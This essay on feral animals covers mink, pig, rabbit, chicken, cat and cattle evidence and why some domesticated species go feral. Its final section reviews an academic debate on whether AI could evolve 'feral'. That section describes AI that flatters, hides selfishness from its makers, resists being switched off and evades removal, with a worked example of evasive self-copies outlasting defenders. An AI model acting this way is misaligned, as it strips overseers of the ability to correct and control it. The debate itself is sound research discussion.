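Producers argue that farming supports rural incomes and that inspection can guarantee decent treatment, citing WelFur, the industry's own welfare label. Euractiv's *L’industrie de la fourrure se fracture alors que Bruxelles réfléchit à l’avenir* reports that one large producer set up a rival auction house after a dispute over who may use the label. The economic argument has some force in the few districts where farms remain, though a report for a campaign group found that a ban would cost less than bringing farms up to German standards.

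The welfare argument is weaker. In *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, an opinion from the EU's food safety authority, Nielsen, Álvarez and colleagues (2025) concluded that current cages can't prevent or substantially reduce the harm caused by restricted movement or by having no chance to explore and forage. Stakeholders had asked the panel to consider how domesticated the animals are, but it declined, citing evidence that domestication has not changed their basic needs.

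## Do feral animals return to the wild form?

Feral animals seldom return completely to the ancestral form. In *On the Origin of Species*, Charles Darwin reported that naturalists commonly believed domestic varieties gradually revert to their original stock when they run wild, but he objected that he had "in vain endeavoured to discover on what decisive facts" they based this view. Darwin Online's comparison of the editions shows that he kept the objection from 1859 to 1872.

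Darwin also pointed out that many strongly altered breeds could not survive in the wild. Animals that do go feral therefore tend to come from stock that breeders have changed less, and may look fairly wild from the start. He did know of partial returns to the wild form, such as feral pigs in Jamaica that had striped young like those of wild boar.

### Three causes of a wilder animal

An animal can change within its lifetime, through learning or the way its body develops. Gering and colleagues report that feral roosters, quail and guppies are more fearful, more aggressive and more alert to predators than domestic ones. Learning and inheritance could both produce this difference, and nobody has systematically measured how much each contributes.

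Raising wild animals in captivity is one way to separate inherited changes from the effects of captivity itself. In *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation*, Cucchi, Neaux and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment with 24 French wild boar, caught at six months old and kept until they were 25 months old. Some lived in a large enclosure and others in stalls of 100 square metres. The researchers expected captivity to stunt the animals' brains, but their brains were slightly larger than those of boar that hunters had shot. The rich food may explain the difference, but so could chance. The domestic pig's smaller brain is therefore probably inherited rather than caused by each pig's life in captivity. The test isn't perfect, because the boar had spent their first six months in the wild.

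Natural selection on inherited variation takes generations, and works fastest on gene variants that the founders already carried. Suppose each copy of a useful variant leaves 5 per cent more copies per generation than the alternative does. After 50 generations, the ratio of the useful variant to the alternative has grown by a factor of

1.05^50 ≈ 11.5.

In the time a variant takes to rise from 10 to 56 per cent of the population, a new mutation that started as one copy in 2,000 is still below 1 per cent. Most feral populations are young, so their evolution depends heavily on which variants their founders happened to carry.

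Feral animals can also gain genes by mating with wild relatives, as the ancestors of many feral pigs in America did with wild boar. The offspring may look wilder after a single generation, even though selection has not reversed the effects of domestication. Zhang and colleagues consider this interbreeding a major obstacle to studying feral genomes, because few feral populations are isolated from both their wild and their domestic relatives.

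### Brain size

Domesticated mammals usually have smaller brains for their body size than their wild ancestors. Possible reasons include an easier life, selection for docility, and the energy that fast growth and large litters use up. Most studies have found that feral animals keep the smaller brain.

Feral American mink in Poland are an exception. Pohle, Zalewski and colleagues (2023), in *Domestication effect of reduced brain size is reverted when mink become feral*, compared 292 skulls: 35 from wild mink in North America, 54 from Polish fur farms and 203 from feral mink in Poland. They measured the volume of each braincase by filling it with small steel beads, then divided by the cube of the skull's length to allow for body size. On this measure, farm males were 23 per cent below wild males, and farm females 29 per cent below wild females. Feral males were only 7 per cent below wild males,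 and feral females 8 per cent below wild females.

| Male mink | Wild | Farm | Feral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skull length | 64.5 mm | 73.9 mm | 68.8 mm |
| Braincase volume | 1,115 mm³ | 1,275 mm³ | 1,272 mm³ |
| Relative volume (wild = 100) | 100 | 77 | 93 |

Male farm mink had larger braincases than wild males, but fur farmers had bred them for size and the rest of the body had grown even more. Feral males had shorter skulls than farm males but almost exactly the same braincase volume. The feral mink recovered their relative brain size because their bodies shrank, although the Max Planck Society's *Feral genius* (2023) describes the brains as growing back within 50 generations.

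The measure also exaggerates the loss of brain size in farm mink. Large mammals generally have smaller brains for their size than small ones, and even among wild mink, the males scored about 14 per cent lower than the smaller females. Part of the drop in farm mink is probably also due to their larger bodies.

Pohle's team think mink may have unusually flexible brains. Weasels, their close relatives, shrink their skulls and brains in winter and regrow them in spring. Farm mink have also kept all the regions of the wild brain, though some are smaller. Nobody has yet tested whether a feral mink's brain works like a wild one's.

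Feral pigs in Australia did not recover in this way. Cucchi and colleagues scanned 92 adult pig and boar skulls, including 18 from feral pigs in the Northern Territory, and used the width of the spinal cord opening to adjust for body size. They expected two centuries in a demanding environment to have enlarged the brain, but the feral pigs' brain volume was 14 per cent below that of wild boar. The researchers conclude that the pigs' brains shrank further after they went feral, and suggest that drought and hunger favoured a brain that uses less energy.

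It is doubtful that the feral pigs' brains had shrunk further than those of domestic pigs. None of the differences between the feral pigs and the domestic breeds was statistically significant, and Cucchi and colleagues estimated that mainland European breeds had brains 18 per cent smaller than those of hunted boar. But the skulls do show that the feral pigs had not regained the brain size of wild boar.

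After about a century in the wild, the feral pigs of the Galápagos Islands also had brains about 30 per cent smaller than those of wild boar, relative to body size. That figure comes from older research with different methods, so it doesn't mean that Galápagos pigs lost more than Australian ones. However, the relative sizes of their brain regions had partly returned to the wild pattern. In Sardinia, feral pigs regained a larger brain with more densely packed nerve cells in the regions that process smell. But Pohle and colleagues report that these regions lack proteins important to the wild boar's keen sense of smell, so a larger brain doesn't prove that a lost ability has returned.

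Dingoes have larger brains than domestic dogs of similar body size, according to a 2018 study that contradicted earlier ones. Gering and colleagues suggest that dingoes have had more time, since they have been feral for thousands of years. Time alone can't be enough, because Mediterranean sheep have also been feral for thousands of years and still have small brains. The dingo's ancestors may also have left human care before dogs' brains shrank as much as they have in modern breeds.

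The largest sample is of rabbits. *From wild to domestic and in between* (Sherratt, Böhmer and colleagues, 2025) measured 912 skulls: 59 from wild rabbits in Spain, Portugal and south-western France, 121 from domestic rabbits and 732 from feral ones. For a given skull size, domestic rabbits had smaller braincases and longer faces than wild rabbits, and feral rabbits were in between on both measures. But skull shape changed with size differently in feral rabbits than in either of the other groups, so it could not have been predicted by assuming that feral rabbits move straight back from the domestic form towards the wild one.

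### Chickens, sheep, rabbits and cats

Genomes can show whether natural selection has undone the changes that breeders made. In *Feralisation targets different genomic loci to domestication in the chicken*, Johnsson, Gering and colleagues (2016) sequenced 23 feral chickens from Kauai, where storms in the 1980s and 1990s had freed many domestic birds. As in the dingo study, they looked for stretches of DNA in which the animals were unusually alike, a sign of recent selection.

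They found 37 such stretches, and just over two-thirds did not match regions that selection had changed in domestic chickens. In about 25 of the 37, the DNA was closer to that of domestic chickens than to that of the junglefowl with which Kauai's birds had interbred. Selection therefore seems to have acted largely on variants from domestic chickens. Two mutations that nearly all modern domestic chickens carry were still present on Kauai alongside the wild versions.

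The team used a laboratory cross between junglefowl and laying hens to learn what the favoured regions do. In these birds, the activity of SEMA3A, a gene from the regions, was linked to broodiness, a hen's readiness to sit on her eggs. Breeders have almost eliminated brooding from laying hens because a hen that sits stops laying, but in the wild, eggs won't hatch unless a hen sits on them. Other genes from the regions were linked to comb size, which affects mating success.

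As with the dingoes, chance could explain some of these stretches, and Johnsson and colleagues had no samples from before the storms. Selection could also have acted on the junglefowl before the domestic birds arrived.

Scientists have tracked individual Soay sheep on St Kilda since the 1960s, so they can see directly which animals leave more young. Dark sheep are larger, and size is an advantage, yet dark coats are becoming rarer because the gene for them lies close to other variants that reduce fitness. Light coats, which people once bred for, are becoming more common.

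People also favoured a gene variant that gives rams smaller horns. This variant helps a ram live longer, but large horns help him mate. Rams with one copy of each variant get much of both benefits and have high fitness, so natural selection keeps both variants in the flock.

Introduced rabbits provide better evidence that domestic traits disappear. Andrade and colleagues (2024), in *Selection against domestication alleles in introduced rabbit populations*, analysed 297 rabbit genomes from three continents. Uppsala University's *How the domestic rabbit became a marauding invader* (2024) reports that all six feral populations in the study had both wild and domestic ancestry. Gering and colleagues had cited Australia's rabbits as endoferal, meaning purely domestic in origin, but this mixed ancestry makes them a poor example.

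In feral rabbits, selection tended to remove the variants that domestication had made common, especially those with drastic effects. Albino and fully black rabbits are typically absent, presumably because predators see them easily. A mutation that only dilutes the coat colour survives, since it hardly affects camouflage. Selection also acted on genes involved in behaviour and the nervous system, and the researchers think it removed variants for tameness.

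The rabbit and chicken results differ partly because Kauai's domestic birds had been loose for only a few decades, while many rabbit populations are much older. The studies also used different methods, and a search for stretches of DNA where all the birds are alike will miss a domestic variant that is only gradually becoming rarer.

Both studies also suggest that evolution can take a different course each time. In the rabbits, selection mostly affected different parts of the genome in each population, though some of the strongest shared signals were near genes for brain function. Andrade and colleagues attribute the differences to the founders' great genetic diversity.

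In cats, chance seems to have mattered more than adaptation. *Impact of feralization on evolutionary trajectories* (Nieto-Blázquez, Gómez-Suárez and colleagues, 2024) compared four feral cats from Dirk Hartog Island in Australia and four from Kaho'olawe in Hawaii with 11 domestic cats. Cats have lived on both islands for up to 200 years, and few or no people live there now. The Australian group differed strongly from the domestic cats in 105 genes and the Hawaiian group in 94, and 20 of these genes were on both lists.

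If each list were a random draw from about 20,000 genes, we'd expect the two to share

105 × 94 / 20,000 ≈ 0.5 genes.

An overlap of 20 is far larger, but it isn't good evidence that both populations adapted in the same way. The researchers compared both with the same 11 domestic cats, so anything unusual about those 11 would appear in both lists. With only four cats per island, chance family resemblances also affect the results. Nieto-Blázquez and colleagues attribute most of the differences to random changes in small populations, and many of the rest to the end of the selection that came with domestication. They see only a minor role for adaptation to island life.

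### Old traits from new genes

Even when a wild trait returns, the original gene may not have changed back. Rice is the best example. Wild rice drops its seeds when they ripen, which plant scientists call shattering. Farmers favoured plants that kept their seeds until harvest, a trait partly due to a change in a gene called *sh4*. Weedy rice in the United States descends from crop rice and drops its seeds again, although it still carries the domestic version of *sh4*. Changes elsewhere in the genome restored shattering, and their locations differ between the two main groups of American weedy rice.

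In South-East Asia, weedy rice regained shattering at least partly by crossing with wild rice and acquiring the wild version of *sh4*. A farmer would see the same nuisance in both regions. Different genetic changes can produce the same trait because most traits depend on many genes, and a change in one can make up for a change in another.

### Bred traits that persist

Some traits persist because they help in the wild, as large litters seem to help feral pigs. Fast growth can also help, but it can be harmful, as in farmed salmon, so the benefit depends on where the animals live and what they eat.

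Large size has also persisted in some feral animals. The skulls of feral male mink in Poland are 7 per cent longer than those of wild males in North America. Feral rabbits are generally much larger than wild ones, and Sherratt and colleagues found that climate, as measured by latitude, explained little of the variation in size. They suggest that a lack of large predators may allow rabbits' size to vary more. Large size may therefore persist because it does little harm. Domestic coat colours, which are still common in feral pigs on Pacific islands, may persist for the same reason.

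### Comparison with the wrong ancestor

Many studies compare feral animals with domestic animals that are not their ancestors. Suppose a feral population descends from an old breed whose brain was 10 per cent smaller than the wild form's, and the population's brain size has not changed since. If researchers compare it with a modern breed whose brain is 25 per cent smaller than the wild form's, the feral animals will seem to have regained more than half of the lost brain size.

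This may have affected the mink result. Poland's feral mink descend partly from animals that spread from Belarus, and they were established by about 1980. Farmers kept breeding mink for size after that, so today's farm mink probably are larger and have smaller braincases for their size than the animals that escaped.

The comparison of Australian pigs has the opposite problem. The feral pigs' ancestors may have included pigs from China and Timor as well as Europe, but all the domestic pigs in the study were European. If the Asian pigs already had smaller brains, the feral pigs' brains needn't have shrunk in the wild.

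The cat researchers used German wildcats to represent the wild form, although domestic cats descend from a different kind of wildcat, which lived in the Near East and Egypt. Ancient DNA and old museum skulls could provide better comparisons where they exist.

### What is predictable

Predictions are safest for traits that an animal can hardly live or breed without. Hens that don't sit on their eggs leave no chicks, so brooding should return quickly wherever some of the founders still carry the genes for it. Conspicuous coats should disappear where predators hunt by sight but may persist on an island without predators. Wariness should usually increase, partly because animals learn it.

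Brain size is much harder to predict, and nobody can yet say in advance which genes will change. A good forecast would require knowing which gene variants the founders carried, whether wild relatives live nearby, and what the new surroundings are like. Those surroundings may be quite unlike the wild ancestor's. Kauai's chickens live in towns as well as forests, and drought kills many of Australia's feral pigs. Natural selection adapts animals to the place where they live now, so it would restore the ancestral form only if that form also suited that place.

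## Why some domesticated species establish feral populations and others fail

Feral animals can adapt to a new place only if the first escapees survive and breed there. Pigs, goats, cats and pigeons have done so in many parts of the world, and dromedary camels thrive in Australia's deserts, where their owners released them after switching to trucks. Silkworms have apparently never established feral populations, and most free-roaming dogs stay close to people. A species can also succeed in one place and fail in another. Goats overran many islands but died out on Sable Island.

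Gering and colleagues note that few studies compare feral species with one another. Two global studies of introduced mammals can help test general causes such as climate and litter size. But most of the species they cover are wild, so they provide little evidence about the effects of selective breeding.

### Dependence on people

Domestication has removed or weakened several abilities that the silkworm would need in the wild. Its moths still have wings, but neither sex can fly, according to *Flight Muscle and Wing Mechanical Properties are Involved in Flightlessness*. *A muscle-centered hierarchical breakdown underlies flight loss during silkworm domestication* reports that flight disappeared over more than 5,000 years of domestication, while the wild ancestor still flies long distances. *Genetic Mapping of Climbing and Mimicry* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) examines two caterpillar behaviours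 that domestication has weakened: climbing to find food, and mimicry, which helps wild caterpillars avoid predators.

NARO, Japan's national agricultural research organisation, describes the silkworm as unable to survive or reproduce in nature. Gering and colleagues list it among domesticated animals that have gone feral, which is hard to reconcile with NARO's description. A female lays hundreds of eggs, but fast breeding doesn't help if the young can't reach their food. Domestic genes could still escape if the moths mated with wild relatives, so Japanese farms need ministers' approval to rear genetically modified silkworms. To help officials judge that risk, *Walking activity of silkworm larvae and the possibility of survival* (Shimoda and Kanekatsu, 2016) measured how far the caterpillars walk.

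In most species, dependence on people varies by breed. Gering and colleagues report that selection for fast growth has given meat chickens so many skeletal, circulatory and other disorders that up to a fifth of a flock can die even under a farmer's care. Other chickens thrive in the forests of Kauai. Göttert and Perry contrast the Canaan dog of Israel, which was semi-wild until recently, with the Pekingese, which depends completely on people.

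Most of the world's dogs live outside direct human control, but they feed largely on refuse and handouts, so even a capable dog may be unable to live far from human settlement. The dingo is the main exception, and its ancestors separated from other dogs thousands of years before modern breeds existed.

Most modern breeds of sheep and cattle would probably do badly in the wild too. Wool sheep don't shed their fleece, so people have to shear them. But farmers seldom leave such animals loose long enough to find out, and Gering and colleagues note that biologists usually assume domesticated animals are unfit for the wild without measuring their fitness. Where researchers have measured it, the handicap can be severe, as it was for farmed salmon in Irish and Norwegian rivers. Escaped farm and pet pigs in the United States also seem to do poorly unless they can join established feral pigs.

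### Ninety shipments of rabbits

Domestic rabbits lived in mainland Australia for seventy years without overrunning it. Five arrived in Sydney with the first British colonists in 1788. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) cites records of more than 90 shipments before 1859, at least 30 per cent of which led to releases into the wild. Most of the rabbits were domestic, and settlers described tame animals with floppy ears and fancy coats. The rabbits either died out or stayed near where they started.

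In 1859 Thomas Austin, a settler in Victoria, asked his family in Somerset to send him rabbits to hunt. By a relative's account, they could find only six wild ones, which they took half-grown from nests, so they added seven grey rabbits that villagers kept in hutches. The animals seem to have bred on the 80-day voyage, because 24 arrived. By 1865 Austin reported having killed 20,000 on his estate. Rabbits spread at about 100 kilometres a year, and within 50 years they occupied an area 13 times the size of their native range in Spain and Portugal.

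Alves and colleagues compared the DNA of 62 mainland Australian rabbits with that of domestic breeds and wild rabbits from Britain and France. Fifty-seven of the Australian rabbits belonged to one group with both wild and domestic ancestry, though they came from sites thousands of kilometres apart. Their closest wild relatives were in south-west England, where Austin's family lived. Four rabbits from Sydney descended mainly from domestic stock and belonged to a population that had never spread. The researchers conclude that Austin's rabbits succeeded because their wild ancestry suited them better to life in the wild.

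Luck is an unlikely explanation. Thirty per cent of 90 shipments is 27 releases, and Austin's makes 28. If all 28 had been equally likely to start the invasion, the chance that it would come from the only release known to include wild rabbits is 1 in 28, or less than 4 per cent.

Timing is harder to rule out, because Austin's release was also the last of the 28, after farmers had created more pasture and killed many predators. *Abundance and Dynamics of Small Mammals in New Zealand* gives more weight to pasture. Settlers in New Zealand kept domestic rabbits from the 1820s, but the rabbits didn't spread far without grassy farmland. Wild rabbits, released in the late 1850s, followed the sheep inland and had spread throughout the open country of the South Island by 1900. In the North Island, where farmers took longer to replace the forest with pasture, their spread took until 1948.

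Alves and colleagues argue that if better habitat had been enough, several of Australia's old rabbit populations should have expanded, not just one. This is a good argument, though a population that began to spread slightly earlier could have reached the open land first and absorbed the others. Wild ancestry may not have been enough on its own either. A rabbit from Cattai, near Sydney, had mostly wild British ancestry, yet its population never spread, perhaps because Austin's rabbits had already taken the surrounding land. Austin's rabbits most likely needed both their wild ancestry and the new pasture to spread.

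Wild ancestry also seems to have helped America's feral pigs, nearly all of which are part wild boar. But it isn't essential, since Australia's feral cats, goats and horses had no wild relatives there to breed with. Having wild relatives nearby isn't enough either, since escaped salmon meet wild salmon in many of the rivers they enter and still rarely establish populations of their own.

### Islands without predators

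Amsterdam Island, a 55-square-kilometre island in the southern Indian Ocean, had one of the few feral cattle populations ever recorded. In 1871 a farmer from Réunion tried to settle there, gave up, and left five cattle behind. By 1952 there were about 2,000. An epidemic cut the herd sharply the next year, but it recovered to about 2,000 by 1988, when officials began culling it to protect native species. They killed the last animals in 2010.

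A population that grows from five animals to 2,000 in 81 years increases by an average of only 7.7 per cent a year. A species that breeds slowly can therefore establish a feral population if few of its young die.

*Genomic Reconstruction of the Successful Establishment of a Feralized Bovine Population* (Gautier, Micol and colleagues, 2024) analyzed DNA from 18 of the cattle and confirmed that a handful of animals founded the herd in the late nineteenth century. The cattle were heavily inbred but kept much of the founders' genetic diversity because the herd grew quickly. About three-quarters of their ancestry was European, closest to today's Jersey cattle, and the rest came from the humped zebu cattle of the Indian Ocean islands. Gautier and colleagues also compared the island's climate with the home climates of various breeds and found that cattle from the Channel Islands and Brittany would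 have needed little adaptation.

The island also had no large predators, and neither does St Kilda, where Soay sheep have lived for thousands of years. Alves and colleagues observe that feral rabbits thrive mostly on islands, where predators and competitors tend to be fewer. In the fifteenth century, settlers on Porto Santo, near Madeira, abandoned their village because of rabbits. According to a Portuguese historian, the rabbits all descended from one pregnant female.

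But islands differ from continents in ways besides having fewer large predators. The sea keeps a small group together, so its members can find mates, and an owner is less likely to come back for a lost animal. The goats and hogs on Sable Island died out even though they had no large predators. Cattle can also go feral on land that people use heavily. About 1,000 feral cattle live in urban parts of Hong Kong, according to *The genome landscape of Hong Kong feral cattle*, though cities have few large predators too. A convincing test would compare the same breed on similar islands with and without large predators.

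### Climate, food and breeding rate

Broennimann, Petitpierre and colleagues (2021) analysed 979 introductions of 173 mammal species in *Distance to native climatic niche margins explains establishment success of alien mammals*. For each release site, they calculated how far its climate lay inside or outside the range of climates in the species' native home. They compared the possible causes on a common scale, on which the number of animals released had an effect of 0.56, climate match 0.31 and litters per year 0.27. The plausible range for litters per year ran from −0.27 to 0.82, so its true effect could be zero.

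A poor climate match doesn't always prevent success, since 230 of the 787 successful introductions were at sites outside the native range of climates. Broennimann and colleagues think that many species could live in a wider range of climates than they do at home, where competitors may keep them out of some areas. For a domesticated animal, the climate that matters may be that of the breed's home. The Amsterdam Island cattle were suited to the island because their ancestors came from the coasts of north-western Europe, regardless of where people first domesticated cattle.

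The evidence on breeding rate comes mainly from *The role of life history traits in mammalian invasion success* (Capellini, Baker and colleagues, 2015). Among 149 introduced species, those with larger litters were more likely to have established a population somewhere. Each extra offspring per litter raised the probability by a relative 3.8 per cent, for example from 50 per cent to about 52. The true effect may be larger, because people mostly chose productive species to introduce, which left few slow breeders for comparison. Still, horses, camels and cattle have all gone feral, even though they usually have one young at a time.

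Neither study tested whether a varied diet helps a species establish feral populations. The idea fits pigs and goats, which eat almost anything, and silkworms, which depend on mulberry leaves and have no feral populations. But a narrow diet seems to be no obstacle where the food is common, since feral cats live on meat and feral sheep can live largely on grass.

### Why repeated releases matter

Even when a single release is very likely to fail, many releases together may succeed. Suppose each group has an independent chance p of founding a population. All n groups fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

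1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each release has a 2 per cent chance of establishing a feral population, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18 per cent after ten releases and 64 per cent after 50. It takes 149 releases to reach 95 per cent. A farming district can easily lose that many small groups of animals over a few decades without anybody treating any single escape as important.

The formula overestimates the chance of success when all the releases share the same weakness. Suppose a breed has only a one in ten chance of being able to live in a certain region at all, and that if it can, each release has a 20 per cent chance of success. The average chance per release is still 2 per cent, but the chance that at least one of 50 releases succeeds is now only about 10 per cent, because all 50 fail if the breed is unsuitable. Australia's early domestic rabbits may have had a similar shared weakness,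 so that more shipments of the same stock would have added little. The chance of success rose when a shipment of different rabbits arrived.

Poor habitat can also make a feral population unlikely to establish. Tabak, Webb and Miller (2018), in *Propagule size and structure, life history, and environmental conditions affect establishment success*, simulated wild pigs for ten years after a single release, using survival and birth rates from Germany. In woods with several kinds of nut tree, or near crops, a group of 50 or more had a better than 90 per cent chance of establishing a population. In woods with only one kind of nut tree, the chance never rose above 26 per cent, even when 10,000 pigs were released.

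Large groups have an advantage in this model partly because it defines success as a growing population with at least 60 pigs after ten years, and a group of 50 starts only ten short. The model also leaves out other foods that hungry pigs might switch to, so the 26 per cent limit may be too low for real woods.

Releases can also improve one another's chances of success, in which case the formula underestimates the chance of establishment. If a few pigs escape every year, newcomers can join the survivors of earlier groups, provide mates and reduce inbreeding, as Tabak and colleagues point out. Spreading releases over time also helps, because ten groups released in one dry summer may all die of thirst, while ten groups released over ten years will probably include some that meet better weather. Steady escapes from farms provide both advantages, and American mink in Europe had them for decades.

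Capellini and colleagues found that species introduced to five or more places were much more likely to have established themselves. This is partly because they counted a species as successful if it had established even one population, so each extra introduction gave it another chance. A species with a 20 per cent chance at each place would have a 67 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Broennimann and colleagues avoid this problem by judging each introduction separately, so their result is better evidence that numbers matter.

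### Failures that nobody recorded

About 80 per cent of the introductions in Broennimann and colleagues' data succeeded. The true share must be much lower, because usually nobody records it when a few animals escape and die, while a surviving population attracts attention for years. Broennimann and colleagues acknowledge that failed accidental introductions are hard to document, and 88 per cent of the introductions in their data were deliberate.

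The distortion could be large. The records contain 787 successes and 192 failures. If people recorded every success but only one failure in ten, there were really 1,920 failures, and the success rate was

787 / (787 + 1,920) = 29 per cent.

Most of the unrecorded failures probably involved small groups, such as a pair of rabbits from a broken hutch. If so, the data understate the advantage of releasing many animals and make success from a few founders, as with the five cattle on Amsterdam Island, look more common than it is.

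The same gap makes it hard to say which domesticated species have failed to establish feral populations. Guinea pigs breed quickly, eat many plants and live in many homes, yet Gering and colleagues don't list them among the animals that have gone feral. Their absence may mean that escaped guinea pigs nearly always die, or only that the list is incomplete, since it also leaves out Australia's feral water buffalo.

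Among the proposed causes, the loss of survival traits has the strongest evidence, because researchers have measured it directly in silkworms and salmon. It also limits the effect of the other causes, since releasing more animals doesn't help if none can survive and breed in the wild. The number of animals released ranks second. It has the largest effect in the global data, and a bias in those data probably makes the effect look smaller than it is. Climate match is third. Wild ancestry comes next, supported by the rabbit and pig cases, although other things changed at the same time in both. The evidence on litter size covers many species but points to a small effect. Freedom from predators may matter more than litter size, but the evidence for it consists mostly of island cases with no proper comparison. Diet breadth comes last because hardly anyone has tested it.

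## The dispute over whether AI could go feral

Companies copy the AI systems that work well and build later versions from them, so some researchers expect AI to evolve. They disagree about whether people will control which systems reproduce, as they do with livestock, or whether AI will evolve without that control, as feral animals do. In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. The present dispute began in 2023 and reached the letters pages of the journal Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) in July 2026.

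### Three conditions for natural selection

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection can occur without genes or living things if three conditions set out by the geneticist Richard Lewontin are met. Individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others.

Hendrycks thinks AI meets all three conditions for natural selection. AI varies because companies, armies and private users adapt it to different jobs. Developers build new systems by modifying old ones, and even when they train a model from scratch they reuse designs and data that worked before, which is enough for inheritance. Systems that perform well gain users and imitators, while others disappear.

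The effect of these conditions is easy to calculate. Suppose a share q of AI systems has some inherited trait, and each of these leaves r times as many copies per generation as a system without it. In the next generation the share with the trait is

qr / (qr + 1 − q).

If 1 per cent of systems have the trait and r is 1.1, 54 per cent have it after 50 generations. If r is 0.9, fewer than one in 10,000 have it by then. The three conditions are met in both cases, so meeting them doesn't determine whether a harmful trait will spread. That depends on whether r is above or below one, which is what most of the dispute is about.

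Hendrycks expects r to be above one for selfish traits. By "selfish" he means behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, with or without intent. A male lion is selfish in this sense when he kills another male's cubs so that their mother will mate with him. A company whose AI is told not to get caught breaking the law may beat one whose AI must never break it, because the first AI has more options. An AI that runs part of a firm's daily work is harder to switch off, so it lasts longer. People also reward AI for telling them what they already believe, which favours flattery.

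Hendrycks thinks competition will stop developers from rejecting such systems, even if they might prefer to. He points out that they have already given up rule-based programs, which people could inspect, for deep learning, which performs better but which even its makers don't fully understand. This shows that competition can override a preference for transparency, but not that it favours selfish AI. Hendrycks doesn't regard the outcome as settled, and proposes better-designed goals for AI, limits on what it may do, and institutions that reward cooperation.

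### Who controls reproduction

Boudry and Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that the three conditions are too weak to support his prediction, because dog breeding meets them too. Dogs vary, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because owners kill aggressive dogs or keep them from breeding. How a population evolves depends on who controls its reproduction, which is also the usual test of whether an animal is domesticated.

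AI is still domesticated by that test. People decided to build and release GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by competing with other models and making altered copies of itself. Some developers use programs that generate many variants and keep the best, but people start and stop those programs and decide what counts as best. Boudry and Friederich also expect developers to remove systems that seem deceitful or power-seeking, which would put r below one for those traits.

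Boudry and Friederich say that whether breeding counts as a kind of natural selection is only a question of wording. Hendrycks ignores the difference between the two because it doesn't affect whether Lewontin's conditions for natural selection are met. But his evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from lions, cuckoos and parasites, whose reproduction nobody controlled. He uses a broad meaning of natural selection, which includes breeding, to show that it applies to AI, then predicts the result using a narrow meaning that excludes breeding. Boudry and Friederich are right to object to this.

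They add that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, an idea they take from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. In the most Darwinian cases, offspring inherit only from their parents, each change is small, and nobody plans the changes. AI developers, by contrast, borrow from rivals, redesign whole systems at once, and can partly foresee the results.

Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, because its traits reflect what its breeders want, or at least what they reward. An army could select AI for its ability to kill, just as some breeders have selected dogs to fight, and the AI would be fully domesticated as long as people controlled its copying.

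Boudry and Friederich also doubt that competition must erode safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about crashes, regulators set standards and courts award damages. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has many more uses, each with its own ways of going wrong, and engineers understand it less well. Another weakness of the comparison is that plane crashes make the news, whereas a customer whom an AI flatters or misleads may be satisfied with it.

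A clever AI might also work out what its makers are selecting for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI must already be selfish, so the hiding can't explain how selection made it selfish. For the hiding to count as Darwinian, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the designers ever responding effectively. This is a fair answer to Hendrycks's argument about selection, but they acknowledge that it doesn't apply if AI becomes selfish in some other way.

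Boudry and Friederich would expect the results that Hendrycks fears if AI systems copied themselves without supervision, with differences between the copies, and competed for computing power and money. Such systems would have gone feral, in the terms used for animals, and Boudry and Friederich accept that this could happen by accident or on purpose.

### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in PNAS on evolvable AI, meaning AI systems that copy themselves with inherited variation, so that selection can act on them. In the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, they distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people choose what is copied, from an ecosystem scenario, in which success at spreading decides it. This distinction is close to the one Boudry and Friederich draw between domesticated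 and feral AI.

The paper's examples of ecosystems include Tierra, a program in which small pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a long essay on the paper, Boudry accepts the example and notes that such systems produced parasites, and parasites of parasites, without anyone selecting for them. Tierra's organisms couldn't leave the computers they ran on, but they show that cheating can evolve in very simple code.

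The paper argues that current research is moving towards the ecosystem scenario. It cites the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents rewrite their own code and the better versions produce further versions. Boudry replies that the versions succeed mainly by scoring well on coding tests that people chose. He is right about that, so the system fits the breeder scenario, although the agents do much of the work a human designer would once have done.

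The trio object to the comparison with livestock mainly because breeders selected for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't affect people's ability to control the animals. People control animals largely because people are cleverer, so selecting AI for cognitive ability, as developers do, could remove that advantage. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, states that the danger could also come well before AI matches human intelligence. The rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects, even though it has no intelligence.

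Boudry answers that programmers have improved chess computers for decades, to the point where no grandmaster can beat them, and the machines are no harder to control. The example does show that ability and the urge to escape are separate. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an AI agent that writes code and operates other computers has the means to get around its controls, whatever leads it to do so. Chess is therefore too narrow a case to settle the empirical question of whether greater ability makes AI harder to control.

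Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also argue that any imperfect attempt to control copying selects for the ability to evade control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. In an invented example, a million copies of an AI are loose and 1,000 of them are unusually hard to find. In each round, defenders remove 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only 90 per cent of the evasive ones, and then each survivor multiplies to 20. The ordinary copies shrink to a fifth of their number each round while the evasive ones double. After three rounds there are about 8,000 of each. The defenders have cut the total by 98 per cent and seem to be winning, but the total rises in every later round.

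If one in ten evasive copies survives each round of removal and each survivor multiplies to five, the evasive copies halve every round and eventually die out. Selection still favours evasion, since the evasive copies decline more slowly than the rest, but imperfect control is enough to eliminate them. Success depends on whether defenders can remove even the most evasive variant faster than it copies itself, and whether still more evasive variants appear in the meantime.

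The trio fear that AI could go feral quickly, because it could pass on what it had learned and improve itself by design instead of relying on chance mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes their suggestion that a language model might work out what abilities it needs to survive, then find and add the code for them, somewhat as bacteria pick up resistance genes from other species.

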